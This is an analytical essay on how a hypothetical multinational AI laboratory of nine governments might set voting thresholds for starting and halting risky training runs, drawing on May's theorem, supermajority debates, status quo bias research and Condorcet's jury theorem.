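Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply reasoning similar to Buchanan and Tullock's to states rather than citizens. They expect four factors to influence the choice of voting rule, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that quotes them at length. Two of the factors are decision costs and exploitation costs, which closely match the two costs in Buchanan and Tullock's model. A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs, since fewer states can be outvoted. The other two are heterogeneity, meaning that some states gain or lose more than others from the same decisions, and discount factors, the weight that states give to the future.

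Posner and Sykes predict that similar states will accept lower thresholds, and so will patient states (those with high discount factors), which tend to be rich. This is probably because a patient government cares more about the long-run benefits of cooperation than about losing today's vote. An organisation of rich states should therefore have lower thresholds than one that also includes poor states. By this reasoning, the nine wealthy allies in Forethought's plan could accept a lower threshold than the members of a laboratory that included China, India or Brazil.

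*The Costs of Decision-Making* argues that differences between members make bargaining harder, which favours a low threshold, but also make members more afraid of being outvoted, which favours a high one. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that diverse groups should do fewer things together. For a laboratory with diverse member countries, that could mean joint control of the most dangerous runs and national control of everything else. Buchanan and Tullock also warn that their analysis has little relevance where one predictable coalition starts with a clear advantage, as the United States and its closest allies might.

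The right to leave can reduce a member's external costs. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted votes than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later exploitation. In an AI laboratory, this insurance would mainly help governments that oppose a halt and are outvoted, because, if the treaty allowed it, they could leave and fund work elsewhere. A government that was outvoted in opposing a deployment would still be exposed to an accident after it left.

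### Costs to people outside the laboratory

Countries that never joined are exposed in the same way, but the calculus counts only costs to members. All nine members could approve a deployment that made each of them better off while most of the risk fell on the rest of the world, and the external cost in the model would be zero.

Including non-members could change the threshold considerably. In the illustrative calculation, deployment takes seven votes because *L* is 3.5 times *c*. If outsiders bear four times as much of the external cost as members do, and the decision cost stays the same, *L* becomes 17.5 times *c* and the best threshold rises to nine. But outsiders could also benefit from a good model and lose from its delay. If the cost of delay grew by the same factor as the cost of a bad deployment, the threshold would remain at seven. The case for a higher start threshold therefore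 requires harms to spread further than benefits. That is plausible for a laboratory whose members keep most of the profits and the strategic advantage, since an accident could also harm people outside their borders.

Even unanimity would protect outsiders only if at least one member was willing to vote on their behalf. Buchanan and Tullock's remedy for costs to outsiders is to enlarge the group. *The Costs of Decision-Making* recommends adding the excluded jurisdictions as long as the costs they suffer exceed the extra decision costs of including them. For a dangerous deployment, that could justify a very large membership. Waiting for so many governments to respond would be much harder for a halt, when each day of debate may add to the harm. A laboratory could therefore consult widely before a deployment and leave halts to the original nine, though the outside countries would have no way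 to stop a run that the nine wanted to continue.

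## The objection that unequal thresholds favour one outcome

If starting a run takes seven votes and stopping it takes three, six governments that want the run lose to three that oppose it. If the six opposed the run and the three wanted it, the six would win. Critics of supermajority rules object to this unequal treatment even when the members expect to be better off under the threshold. They usually begin with a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952.

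### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only simple majority meets four conditions when a group chooses between two options. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, states them compactly. Each voter's opinion is 1 for the first option, −1 for the second or 0 for indifference. The rule turns these opinions into a result of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

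- decisiveness: every set of opinions gives exactly one result, which may be a tie;
- anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange opinions with each other;
- neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too;
- positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof begins with equal numbers of voters on the two sides. If everyone switched sides, the numbers would still be equal, so anonymity requires the same result. Neutrality requires the opposite result, and only a tie satisfies both. If one more voter then joins one side, positive responsiveness makes that side win, and further support can't take the win away. The same holds for the other side by neutrality, so the larger side always wins.

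The argument is even simpler when the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, asks what would happen if a minority won. Suppose four of the laboratory's nine members could defeat the other five. By anonymity and neutrality, any four could do so, whether they supported or opposed a run. A run with four supporters would therefore go ahead. If a fifth government then supported it, the four remaining opponents would win and the run would stop. Gaining a supporter would have defeated the run, which contradicts responsiveness.

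For each of the four conditions, Hansen also gives a rule that violates only that one. For example, counting one person's vote twice violates only anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the two options violates only neutrality.

### Which condition seven and three violate

The pair (7, 3) also violates only neutrality, as long as every member votes. Each split has exactly one result, no government's vote counts for more than another's, and extra support never hurts a run. But a run with six supporters and three opponents stops, and it still stops if all nine switch sides. Under a neutral rule it would go ahead in one of those cases. (If members abstain, two separate votes may also fail to be decisive, as in the earlier example with one abstention.)

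A supermajority rule can be neutral, but only if it treats both options alike. Grossi gives a version of the theorem for such rules. If a rule is anonymous and neutral, and extra support never hurts an option, it must set the same threshold above one half for both options and declare a tie when neither reaches it. The pair (7, 7) meets these conditions.

The members therefore have to ask whether a rule should treat running and not running alike, or the status quo and change alike. The pair (7, 7) treats running and not running alike but favours the status quo if a tie leaves things as they are. The pair (7, 3) favours not running, which protects the status quo before a run begins but makes it easy to overturn once the run is under way. Only simple majority, with five votes needed in each direction, is neutral in both senses.

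May's theorem covers only two options. If the laboratory could also continue the run at a smaller scale, one majority might prefer continuing at full scale to halting, another might prefer halting to shrinking the run, and a third might prefer shrinking it to continuing at full scale. May thought a group could build up its choices from votes on pairs. Hansen recounts that the economist Kenneth Arrow replied that this works only if the results are consistent. With three or more options, several other voting methods also meet May's conditions.

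### Why critics want a neutral rule

May proved that unequal thresholds violate neutrality, but he did not prove that neutrality is worth having. Rae gives one reason to value it. Doing nothing is also a policy, so a rule that makes action difficult favours whoever benefits from inaction. He remarks that a rule of universal consent would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child. Similarly, a government with a veto on deployment could withhold a medically useful AI model from countries that needed it far more.

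He is criticising unanimity, but he doesn't think a slightly lower threshold preserves the ideal of consent. He sees no difference in kind between majority rule and any other rule that lets a group overrule even one member. A laboratory that requires seven votes therefore can't justify that threshold by saying its decisions rest on consent, and needs another reason to let three members block a proposal that six support.

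McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, disputes the usual argument for high thresholds, that they protect minorities. He argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it gives an outvoted member the best chance of overturning the result. Suppose a laboratory applies one threshold to every proposal. A member stuck with a bad outcome needs four partners to change it under simple majority, and six if the threshold is seven. Any change that could attract six partners could also attract four, so a higher threshold can only add to the outcomes the member cannot escape. If the threshold were below a majority, two opposing groups could each have enough votes to reverse the other's decisions.

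He also considers the instability of majority rule an advantage. An excluded member can break up the winning coalition by offering part of it a better deal, so nobody has to lose permanently. But members need something to trade. If the nine governments disagree only about how much risk to accept, the coalitions never change and member 5 always has the deciding vote. Members 1 to 3 would lose every vote on runs with an estimated risk between 3% and 5%. They would do better if the laboratory also voted on computing time or the location of data centres, because they could give way on those issues in return for votes to halt.

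The argument also assumes that the threshold is the same in both directions. Under (7, 3), a government needs two partners to stop a run it opposes but six to start one it wants. Under simple majority, it needs four for either. Simple majority therefore gives a better guarantee to a government that fears both kinds of loss equally and doesn't know which it will face, while (7, 3) better protects a government that mainly fears unwanted runs.

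Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2013) that supermajority rules fail to show citizens equal respect. She regards a vote as a judgement, and argues that democracies should presume that citizens' judgements have equal merit. A supermajority rule gives more weight to the judgements of people who favour one answer, usually the existing one. In 2005, for instance, a proposal for electoral reform in British Columbia won 57.7% of the vote but failed because it needed 60%. She also considers the choice of a particular threshold arbitrary.

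Her argument about respect is weaker for a laboratory of states. Equal votes for a country of five million and a country of eighty million give their citizens very unequal weight, so a simple majority of governments doesn't give every person's judgement equal respect. Her objection about power, that a minority with a veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable, applies more directly. She cites the filibuster, the delaying tactic that US senators used against civil rights laws. In the laboratory, any three members could stop a run for any reason. They might be frightened neighbours of the data centre, or leading AI powers that want their own companies to get ahead of the joint project.

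### When nobody can overturn the outcome

McGann's concern for the worst-off member favours simple majority when members can reverse a decision, but a higher threshold when they cannot. Suppose the laboratory releases a model's weights after a five-to-four vote. Once outsiders have copies, the four opponents could not undo the release even if they won over all five supporters. Any protection for them must therefore be in place before the vote. An opponent needs four partners to block the release under simple majority, but only two if release requires seven votes.

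This argument holds only if a later vote could undo the effects of refusing to release the weights. If a delay would let a rival gain a permanent lead, a refusal may be as irreversible as a release. The government that feared the rival would then be stuck with an outcome that no later coalition could overturn, and the argument would favour a lower threshold for release.

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models repeated votes on leaving a union, where leaving is permanent and remaining allows another vote in the next period. The share of voters who would gain from leaving in the short term changes at random between periods. If leaving were reversible, the group would do best to follow the majority each time. Because leaving is permanent, remaining has the extra value of keeping the choice open, so leaving is best only if the share who would gain is large enough to outweigh that value.

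The size of the required majority depends on how much voters care about the future. Suppose that every possible share of winners is equally likely, and that each period matters *δ* times as much as the one before it. The best threshold *c* in the model then satisfies *c* = ½ + *δc*²/2. For illustration, a *δ* of 0.5 gives a threshold of about 59%, or six of nine members, and a *δ* of 0.9 gives about 76%, or seven of nine.

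Moldovanu and Rosar find that a threshold that is too low can be much more harmful than one that is too high. Under simple majority, voters who expect the others to leave soon have little reason to vote against leaving, so the group may leave even when everyone agrees that it would be better never to do so. But they also warn that a supermajority rule can be particularly harmful if leaving is likely to be the better choice in future, because a minority can prevent the group from leaving for a very long time. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) also concludes that a supermajority is best for an irreversible project when voters learn more about their preferences over time. In its model, a higher threshold can even make some voters less cautious in the first vote.

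In both models everyone knows which option is irreversible. But the laboratory's members might disagree about that too, since a government that fears a rival may see a halt as the irreversible option.

### Reasons for favouring one outcome

In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, the legal scholar Michael Rappaport draws on his work with John McGinnis to argue that May's theorem shows only that a rule that violates neutrality by favouring one outcome needs a justification. He compares supermajority rules to the extra hurdles that people prone to overeating put between themselves and food. He considers it reasonable for them to make eating harder because they know they tend to eat too much.

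He gives two examples from politics. Special interests push for public spending, so a higher threshold for spending laws can offset their influence. Constitutional provisions last a long time and are hard to repeal, so they should be of higher quality than ordinary laws, and a higher threshold helps to ensure this.

Both reasons have counterparts in the laboratory. Companies that expect to profit from a model may press their governments to continue a run, and the people exposed to an accident may be too scattered to press back. A high start threshold could correct for this, but its defenders would need evidence that governments do lean towards going ahead. Officials might lean the other way, because the public would blame them for an accident but might never hear of a treatment that arrived late. One way to look for such a bias is the reversal test, which asks whether people who resist a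 change would also resist the opposite change. The argument from durability doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It supports a high threshold more strongly for releasing weights than for starting a run that members can still halt.

Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, lists three grounds for rejecting neutrality. A group may treat some choices as rights that a simple majority should not touch. It may think some answers are correct whatever the voters prefer, perhaps because experts say so. Or it may consider one kind of error worse than another, as courts do when they presume innocence. He calls this last ground prudential. It also covers preferring a known state of affairs to an innovation because the innovation is risky.

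The prudential argument for unequal thresholds suits dangerous AI work best. Nobody has an obvious right that a model not be trained, and experts disagree about the danger. But members could still agree that approving a disastrous training run would be worse than rejecting a harmless one.

Przeworski adds that supermajority rules need not protect the status quo. A group could choose an outcome to privilege and let it prevail whenever a large enough minority supports it, whether or not it is the status quo. He knew of no such rules. The pair (7, 3) would be an example, since it privileges not running and lets three members secure that outcome. The economist Knut Wicksell's tax scheme of 1896 comes close. Rae notes that it would have required a legislature to be unanimous to sustain public spending as well as to increase it, so spending that lost unanimous support would have ended even if it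 was the status quo.

Ordinary supermajority rules protect the status quo in every area, whatever it is, and Przeworski thinks this mostly benefits people with property. He also points out that the protection can be hard to see. When a legislature's two chambers are elected in different ways, a proposal may need far more than half of all legislators to win a majority in each. Similarly, if a laboratory divided its nine members into groups of five and four and required a majority in each, a proposal would need at least six votes, and could fail with seven if only two came from the smaller group. If the requirement also applied to halts, it would protect runs that most members wanted to stop.

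He would prefer explicit rules about which decision criteria apply to which issues. For the laboratory, this means naming the activities that need seven votes. If the treaty required seven votes for everything, three members could block stricter security or a new safety test as easily as a dangerous deployment. A rule that favours caution has to let members adopt protective measures at least as easily as they could under simple majority.

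### Repeated and delayed votes

Schwartzberg doesn't want a bare majority to be able to change everything overnight. In the book's seventh chapter, *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, she proposes protecting constitutions through public deliberation and time delays. She suggests other safeguards in Bullock and Long's *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*. A change might need successive majorities, or separate majorities of the population and of the states. A vulnerable minority could have a veto over the decisions that affect it most, such as those about an Indigenous group's water rights.

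The legal scholar Eric Posner replies in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many* that repeated votes also favour the status quo, unless nobody's preferences change between them, and he doubts that Schwartzberg's method avoids the bias she objects to. He notes that she accepts some protection for the status quo so that people can plan their lives. He also argues that people who voluntarily join clubs, companies and charities almost always adopt some supermajority rules, for stability and to stop temporary majorities from taking advantage of everyone else.

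A simple calculation supports his point about bias. Suppose each of nine members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. The proposal then has a 50% chance of winning a simple majority. If it must win two majority votes, and the members form completely new opinions in between, its chance drops to 25%. A single vote with a threshold of six gives almost the same chance, 25.4%. If nobody changes their mind between the two votes, the chance stays at 50%.

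Delay and a high threshold still have different effects when a disagreement lasts. Five governments that support a run for months can win two majority votes, but they can't provide the seven votes that a supermajority rule requires. A second vote after thirty days would help members who mainly worry about hasty decisions, because it would give them time to examine new test results without letting three governments block the run permanently. But a month's wait is unlikely to satisfy four governments that regard a 4.5% chance of a serious accident as unacceptable.

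The delay should also apply only to starting, because a treaty that required two ballots, thirty days apart, to halt a run would let the run continue in the meantime. Members who accept majority rule could still favour caution by requiring two ballots to start and one to stop, with five votes needed in each ballot. This would also favour stopping, but it would let a lasting majority decide.

Schwartzberg herself accepts that bias in a voting rule may be justified on moral or epistemic grounds in limited circumstances, such as jury decisions and certain civil and political rights. In her sixth chapter, *Constitutionalism without Supermajorities*, she draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet and identifies the prevention of serious moral error as the strongest justification for supermajority rules. Approving a run that might kill many people could be such an error. She and a cautious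 government might then disagree about the evidence that a particular run belongs in that category.

### Who loses when the rule favours caution

In the running example, simple majority allows a run until its estimated risk reaches 5%, while (7, 3) stops it at 3%. The two rules therefore give different results for runs with a risk between those figures, which five or six governments want and the others oppose. If such a run would have led to a medical treatment a year sooner, the cautious rule harms the people who die waiting for it. The delay does less harm to people who are healthy and already prosperous. Some of the people harmed by the halt will live outside the member states, as will some of those it protects from an accident.

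Governments that fear a rival lose in another way, because if a joint run is halted, a similar run may go ahead elsewhere with weaker safeguards. Favouring a halt would then stop the laboratory's work without preventing the danger. The MAGIC proposal would ban large training runs everywhere else, which would weaken this objection if the ban worked. The objection is much stronger against a laboratory that controls only its own computers.

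To justify requiring seven votes to start and three to stop, supporters would therefore have to compare the likely results of running and halting, including what outsiders would do, and show that the difference is large enough. By the earlier calculation, those thresholds are best only if an unwanted run is between 2 and 3.5 times as bad as a lost one. Showing that accidents are somewhat worse than delays might justify six and four, but not seven and three.

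## Bias in people and bias in rules

Critics of a high start threshold may say that its supporters are attached to the status quo. This charge of "status quo bias" can mean that people prefer an option because it is the present one, or that a rule keeps the present option in place even when more voters want the alternative. If six of nine governments want a run and the treaty requires seven votes, the run does not start, though the three opponents may care only about accidents, not about preserving the status quo. Conversely, nine governments that prefer the status quo for its own sake can vote under simple majority, which satisfies neutrality.

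### Experiments on individual choice

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students hypothetical decisions, each worded either neutrally or with one option as the status quo. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money and chooses among four investments. In the status quo version, much of the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the student is told that the taxes and fees for switching are insignificant. Each student saw only one version of each question, so any difference between the groups had to come from the wording or from chance.

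In another question, students divided a safety commission's budget between cars and highways. When there was no current division, 18% of them gave 70% to cars. When that was the current division, 52% chose it, and when a different division was current, 16% did. In 46 of 66 comparisons across all the questions, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular when there was no status quo, and least popular as an alternative to the status quo.

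Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in a formula. When an option was the status quo, its share of choices was about 17 percentage points plus 83% of its share in the neutral version. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. Unpopular options gained most. An option with 10% support would rise to about 25%, while one with 80% would rise only to about 83%.

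People may stick with a choice because they still like it best, rather than out of bias. To separate bias from preference, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared people who faced the same options with different histories. Students running an imaginary airline leased aircraft for two years in a row, with no cost for changing the fleet. When the first year's forecast was good, 87% leased a large fleet. When the good forecast came in the second year, after a bad one, only 66% did. This experiment is closer to the laboratory's situation because the status quo was the students' own earlier decision. However, the evidence was mixed, since two of the four versions of the airline question showed no significant effect.

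They also studied the health insurance of Harvard employees. Only 9.8% of those who enrolled in 1986 chose the university's long-established standard plan, compared with 31% of earlier enrollees, and the difference appeared in every age group. Some of the earlier enrollees may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each, after registering their plans. They estimated that the original study had been too small to measure the effects reliably. The bias appeared clearly for the safety budget, the investments and a choice between jobs, but there was little or no sign of it for the colour of a car. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise caution about calling the bias pervasive. They suggest that the colour question differed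 because people have firmer preferences about colours, and because changing a colour costs nothing and involves little uncertainty.

The effect was strongest for the safety budget, the question most like a government's decision. Even there, Xiao and colleagues note that people might reasonably assume others had already checked the current policy. A government might similarly trust a run because seven members approved it, but that would be a poor reason to continue if alarming test results arrived after the vote.

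### The reversal tests

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) uses "status quo bias" more narrowly, for an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Its main example is a safe technology that raises human intelligence. Many people expect the overall consequences to be bad, but most of them would also reject a technology that lowered intelligence. They therefore have to believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. A quantity that can take many values is unlikely to be at such a point by accident, so Bostrom and Ord suspect bias unless these people can explain why intelligence is.

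Defenders of the status quo can meet the challenge with a good explanation. The cost of changing may exceed the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. The change may also be risky, although Bostrom and Ord count this as a reason only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Evolution may already have found the best value for some features of the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence, partly because evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness.

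Their double reversal test deals with the objection that change itself can do harm. Suppose a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence unless people take a gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount. They take the therapy, and their intelligence stays the same. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so their intelligence will rise unless they add more poison. Hardly anyone would add more. If the higher level is acceptable then, it is hard to see why people should have refused the therapy had there never been any poison.

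### Both sides of an argument about a pause

Suppose some of the laboratory's members want to stop training models stronger than the present ones. A pause would keep capability at its present level, while continuing would keep development at its present pace, so each side can accuse the other of favouring the status quo.

A critic of the pause could ask its supporters to imagine that AI had advanced more slowly and the best models were a generation weaker. If they would rather have today's models, they need to explain why progress was worthwhile up to this point and no further. If they would have stopped at the weaker generation too, they seem to want a freeze at whatever level AI has reached. Supporters could reply that they prefer the weaker models but think withdrawing the current ones is impractical. They may also think that long use has revealed the dangers of today's models, whereas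 nobody yet knows the dangers of the next generation. Or they may want to wait only until better safety tests exist, which doesn't require them to believe that today's level is best.

A supporter of the pause could ask whether its critics treat continued scaling, the training of ever larger models, as the natural state of affairs. Critics who reject a slower pace may also reject a faster one, perhaps because safety testing could not keep up. If so, they need to explain why the present pace is about right. Company budgets and the supply of chips largely determine that pace, and there is little reason to expect them to produce the safest one. A critic might answer that slowing down would let a rival overtake the laboratory. That is a reason not to slow down, but it needs evidence about the rival.

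The double reversal test also works in either direction. Suppose a new training method doubles the pace everywhere, and the members bring it back down with a permanent limit on computing. Later the method stops producing gains, and the pace will fall to half its original level unless they lift the limit. A government that would keep the limit has accepted the slower pace it once opposed. Now suppose instead that an earthquake damages chip factories and halves the pace, and the members restore it with more efficient software. When the factories reopen, the pace will double. A government that would let this happen has accepted the faster pace it once opposed.

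These cases are less decisive than the one about poisoned water. Putting poison back would be absurd, but a cautious government could sensibly limit training when the pace was about to double. A rival's position must also stay the same throughout, or the government would have a new reason to change its mind.

The simple test works best for small changes in a quantity, such as a 10% cut in the computing power allowed for a run. A complete halt is a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord say the test is less conclusive for those. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they claim, and that they overlooked another way to meet its burden of proof.

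### Rational voters who reject what they would later favour

A group can also keep the status quo even when none of its members is biased. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* how this happens when voters know how many of them will gain from a change but not which ones. They apply this mainly to trade. In South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's firmest defender.

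The laboratory could face the same problem if its members voted on halting a large run and giving the computers to smaller projects. Suppose four members know they would gain. The other five know that two of them would gain and three would lose, but each is equally likely to be a winner. If a gain is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, each of the five expects (2 × 1 − 3 × 1)/5 = −0.2 and votes against the halt. Under simple majority the halt fails by four votes to five, although six members would have gained from it. This happens even though no member has made a mistake or is unusually averse to risk.

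Uncertainty can also lead a group to adopt a change that most of its members later regret. Suppose one member knows it will gain 4 from a different change, while the other eight know that two of them will gain 4 and six will lose 1, but not which ones. Each of the eight expects to gain (2 × 4 − 6 × 1)/8 = 0.25, so all nine vote in favour, and the six who lose soon regret their vote.

Fernandez and Rodrik find a bias towards the status quo because voters correct a mistaken adoption but not a mistaken rejection. Once the change is in force, the six losers know who they are and can repeal it. After a rejection, nobody learns who would have gained, so the next vote goes the same way.

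This asymmetry depends on repeal being possible. If repeal took seven votes, the six losers would be stuck, and if the change were the release of an AI model's weights, no vote could reverse it. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Ciccone's comment on the model, gives another reason a change may last. People move into the activities that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome in advance. For example, companies in the member states might build products on a newly deployed AI model, and their governments would then resist withdrawing it.

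When the vote is on halting a run, a low threshold would help with the first kind of error. If three votes were enough, the four members sure of gaining could halt the run, and the others would then find out how they fared. When the vote is on starting a run, a high threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose seven members would gain 1 from a run and two would lose 2, but only four of the winners know it in advance. The other five each expect (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5 = −0.2, so they vote against it. The proposal gets only four of the seven votes it needs, although it would have passed with full information.

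Promising compensation to the losers could win over the uncertain members, but Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the majority might break its promise once the change was in force. The laboratory would therefore do better to guarantee future computing time in the treaty than to leave it to a later vote. Members may also vote against a useful reorganisation if they expect to pay for adapting to it and then see it reversed.

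### Why bias does not settle the threshold

A protective threshold can be justified even if people cling to the status quo. The case for requiring seven votes to start a run depends on how much worse it is to allow an unwanted run than to lose a wanted one. If it is three times as bad, seven remains the best threshold in the earlier calculation, even if some governments favour it out of habit. Bias is still a reason to check governments' estimates of that ratio, because a government used to living without the model may underrate its benefits.

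People who defend a sound threshold can still be biased. A government may defend seven votes only because the treaty already requires seven. The reversal test applies to the number itself, so a government that would reject both six and eight should be able to say why. It can do so if it believes the ratio is 3, but probably not if it would have defended six just as firmly had the treaty required six.

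The record of votes also cannot show whether members are biased. Under the thresholds (7, 5), a run with five supporters continues if it has begun but stays off if it has not, even when every member judges it only on the evidence. Detecting bias would require finding out whether a government's own opinion changed depending on whether the run had begun.

### When a rule offsets or compounds the bias

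If opinions do change in this way, the earlier arithmetic about pairs of thresholds needs a correction. Suppose one member always favours whatever is already happening, and six of the other eight want a run. Under (7, 3), the run cannot start, because it has only six votes. If it were already under way, it would have only two opponents, too few to stop it. The present state therefore persists even though the thresholds add up to ten. Lowering either threshold by one would again give the same result from both starting points. The run would be off with a stop threshold of two, and would go ahead with a start threshold of six.

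Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula gives a rough idea of how far the bias could justify lowering the stop threshold, if governments behaved like the students they studied. Suppose each of the nine members, asked neutrally, would be equally likely to want or oppose a run, independently of the others. A halt that needs five votes would then pass 50% of the time. If the run is already under way, the formula lowers each member's chance of voting to halt from 50% to 41.5%, and the halt passes only 30% of the time. With a stop threshold of four it passes 55% of the time, and with a threshold of three, 80%. Lowering the threshold by about one vote therefore offsets a bias of this size, so the case for a threshold of three has to rest mainly on the harm an unwanted run could do.

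The same bias also works against starting a run, and a high threshold adds to the effect. If a start needs seven votes, the chance of approval falls from 9% to 3%. Members could reasonably accept this if they considered unwanted runs much worse than lost ones, but they should know that they may be counting caution twice, once in the votes and once in the threshold.

Governments might instead be biased towards new technology, in which case a high start threshold would offset the bias. Bias could also differ between members, since those with companies working on the run may become attached to it, while those that only receive reports do not. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected more bias in real decisions than in their questionnaires, because people become committed to their earlier choices and organisations add their own pressure.

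They saw no obvious remedy beyond weighing all the options evenly. A laboratory could make this easier by asking each government to record, before a run begins, the risk estimate at which it would vote to halt. A government that recorded 3% and still wanted to continue at 4% would have to explain what had changed besides the run having started.

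## Voting under uncertainty: error costs, juries and strategic votes

The calculations so far treat a vote as a preference, but a vote can also be evidence. If four of nine governments study the tests and conclude that a model is dangerous, the other five have some reason to wonder whether they missed something. Suppose that all nine want to deploy the model if it is safe and hold it back if it is dangerous, and disagree only about which it is. The threshold then depends on how much evidence their combined votes provide.

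### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet studied votes of this kind in 1785. His theorem, as Goodin and List restate it, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, with *p* above one half, and that votes are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

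If each of nine governments has a 70% chance of judging a model correctly, a majority of them is right 90% of the time. When each government's chance is below one half, the theorem's result reverses, and adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, a new kind of model might have a dangerous ability that the usual tests miss, so that each government had only a 40% chance of judging it correctly. A majority of nine would then be right 27% of the time.

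### When one error costs more than the other

The theorem counts both kinds of mistake equally. To allow for different costs, suppose that *k* of *n* members judge the model safe and the rest judge it dangerous. Each favourable judgement multiplies the odds that the model is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. After these cancel, only the margin between the two sides, 2*k* − *n*, affects the odds. Deployment has the lower expected cost if

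prior odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) ≥ cost ratio.

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone votes, that the model is safe. The cost ratio is the loss from deploying a dangerous model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one.

With nine members, *p* = 0.7 and even prior odds, six favourable votes put the odds of safety at 12.7 to 1, which is enough for a cost ratio of 10. A ratio of 100 requires eight votes and a ratio of 1,000 requires nine. At a ratio of 10,000, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because it gives odds of only about 2,050 to 1. The members would need better evidence before they could deploy.

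| Votes required, of nine | Cost ratios for which this is best | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of rejecting a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 to 2.3 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2.3 to 13 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 13 to 69 | 0.43% | 54% |
| 8 | 69 to 377 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 377 to 2,050 | 0.002% | 96% |

Requiring seven votes is best for ratios from about 13 to 69, but the members would reject more than half of all safe models. That is tolerable if a developer can return with more tests, but much less so if a rejection is final.

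The same formula applies to halting a run. When votes expressed only preferences, requiring seven votes to start and three to stop was best if an unwanted run was between 2 and 3.5 times as bad as losing a wanted one. Here votes are evidence about safety, and six votes to continue against three to stop make the run 93% likely to be safe. Letting three votes stop it therefore makes sense only if an accident would be far more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless halt.

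In the running example, each of the nine members' risk limits implies a cost ratio. Member 1, which halts at a 1% risk, acts as if an accident were 99 times as bad as a needless halt. Member 9, which halts at 9%, acts as if it were about ten times as bad. The formula gives a threshold of eight votes to continue for member 1, seven for members 2 to 7, and six for members 8 and 9. Governments with very different attitudes to risk could therefore agree on a threshold fairly easily, provided they also agreed about *p* and the prior odds.

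Agreement on the prior odds and the members' reliability may be harder to reach, and the number of votes needed is sensitive to both. For a cost ratio of 100, eight votes are needed at even prior odds. If earlier tests make safety four times as likely as danger, seven are enough, and if they make danger four times as likely, all nine are needed. The members' reliability matters even more. At the same cost ratio and even prior odds, even a unanimous vote could not justify deployment if members are right 60% of the time, so a high threshold cannot make up for poor judgement. If they are right 90% of the time, six votes are enough, and a higher threshold would block some deployments that their votes justify.

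### Standards of proof

Goodin and List reach similar results by starting from a standard of proof, the probability that members require before they act. In their model, a 95% standard, roughly what a criminal jury applies, corresponds to a cost ratio of 19. When *p* is 0.7, that standard requires seven of nine votes, while a 90% standard requires six and a 99% standard requires eight.

They also prove an epistemic version of their result about vetoes and ties. No rule can at once apply the same standard in both directions, demand more than "more likely than not", and avoid ties when the evidence favours one side. If the laboratory demands 95% certainty both for going ahead and for stopping, both thresholds are seven, and a vote on a safe model ends in a tie 53% of the time. Such ties become very rare in a large electorate, but nine governments are too few for that.

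Goodin and List also point out that a group can require the same certainty for either conclusion and still need different vote thresholds, if its members didn't start with even odds. Suppose the members initially think a new model is five times as likely to be dangerous as safe, and they require 95% certainty either way. They then need eight votes to conclude that it is safe, but only six to conclude that it is dangerous.

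Because the strength of the evidence depends on the margin between the two sides, the same fraction of votes can provide different evidence in bodies of different sizes. In the basic model, 51 votes out of 99 are as strong as six out of nine, since both give a margin of three. *The epistemology of special majority voting* therefore argues, in its subtitle, that "the proportion is special only in special conditions". If three countries joined the laboratory, it would take eight or nine votes out of twelve to provide the evidence that seven out of nine did before, depending on the exact cost ratio.

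### Nine readers of one evaluation

Governments would rarely judge a model independently. They might all read the same evaluation, prepared by the laboratory's own staff. In the extreme case, every government follows it, so nine votes contain no more information than one. If the evaluation is right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote then gives odds of 2.3 to 1, compared with 2,050 to 1 for nine independent judgments of the same accuracy.

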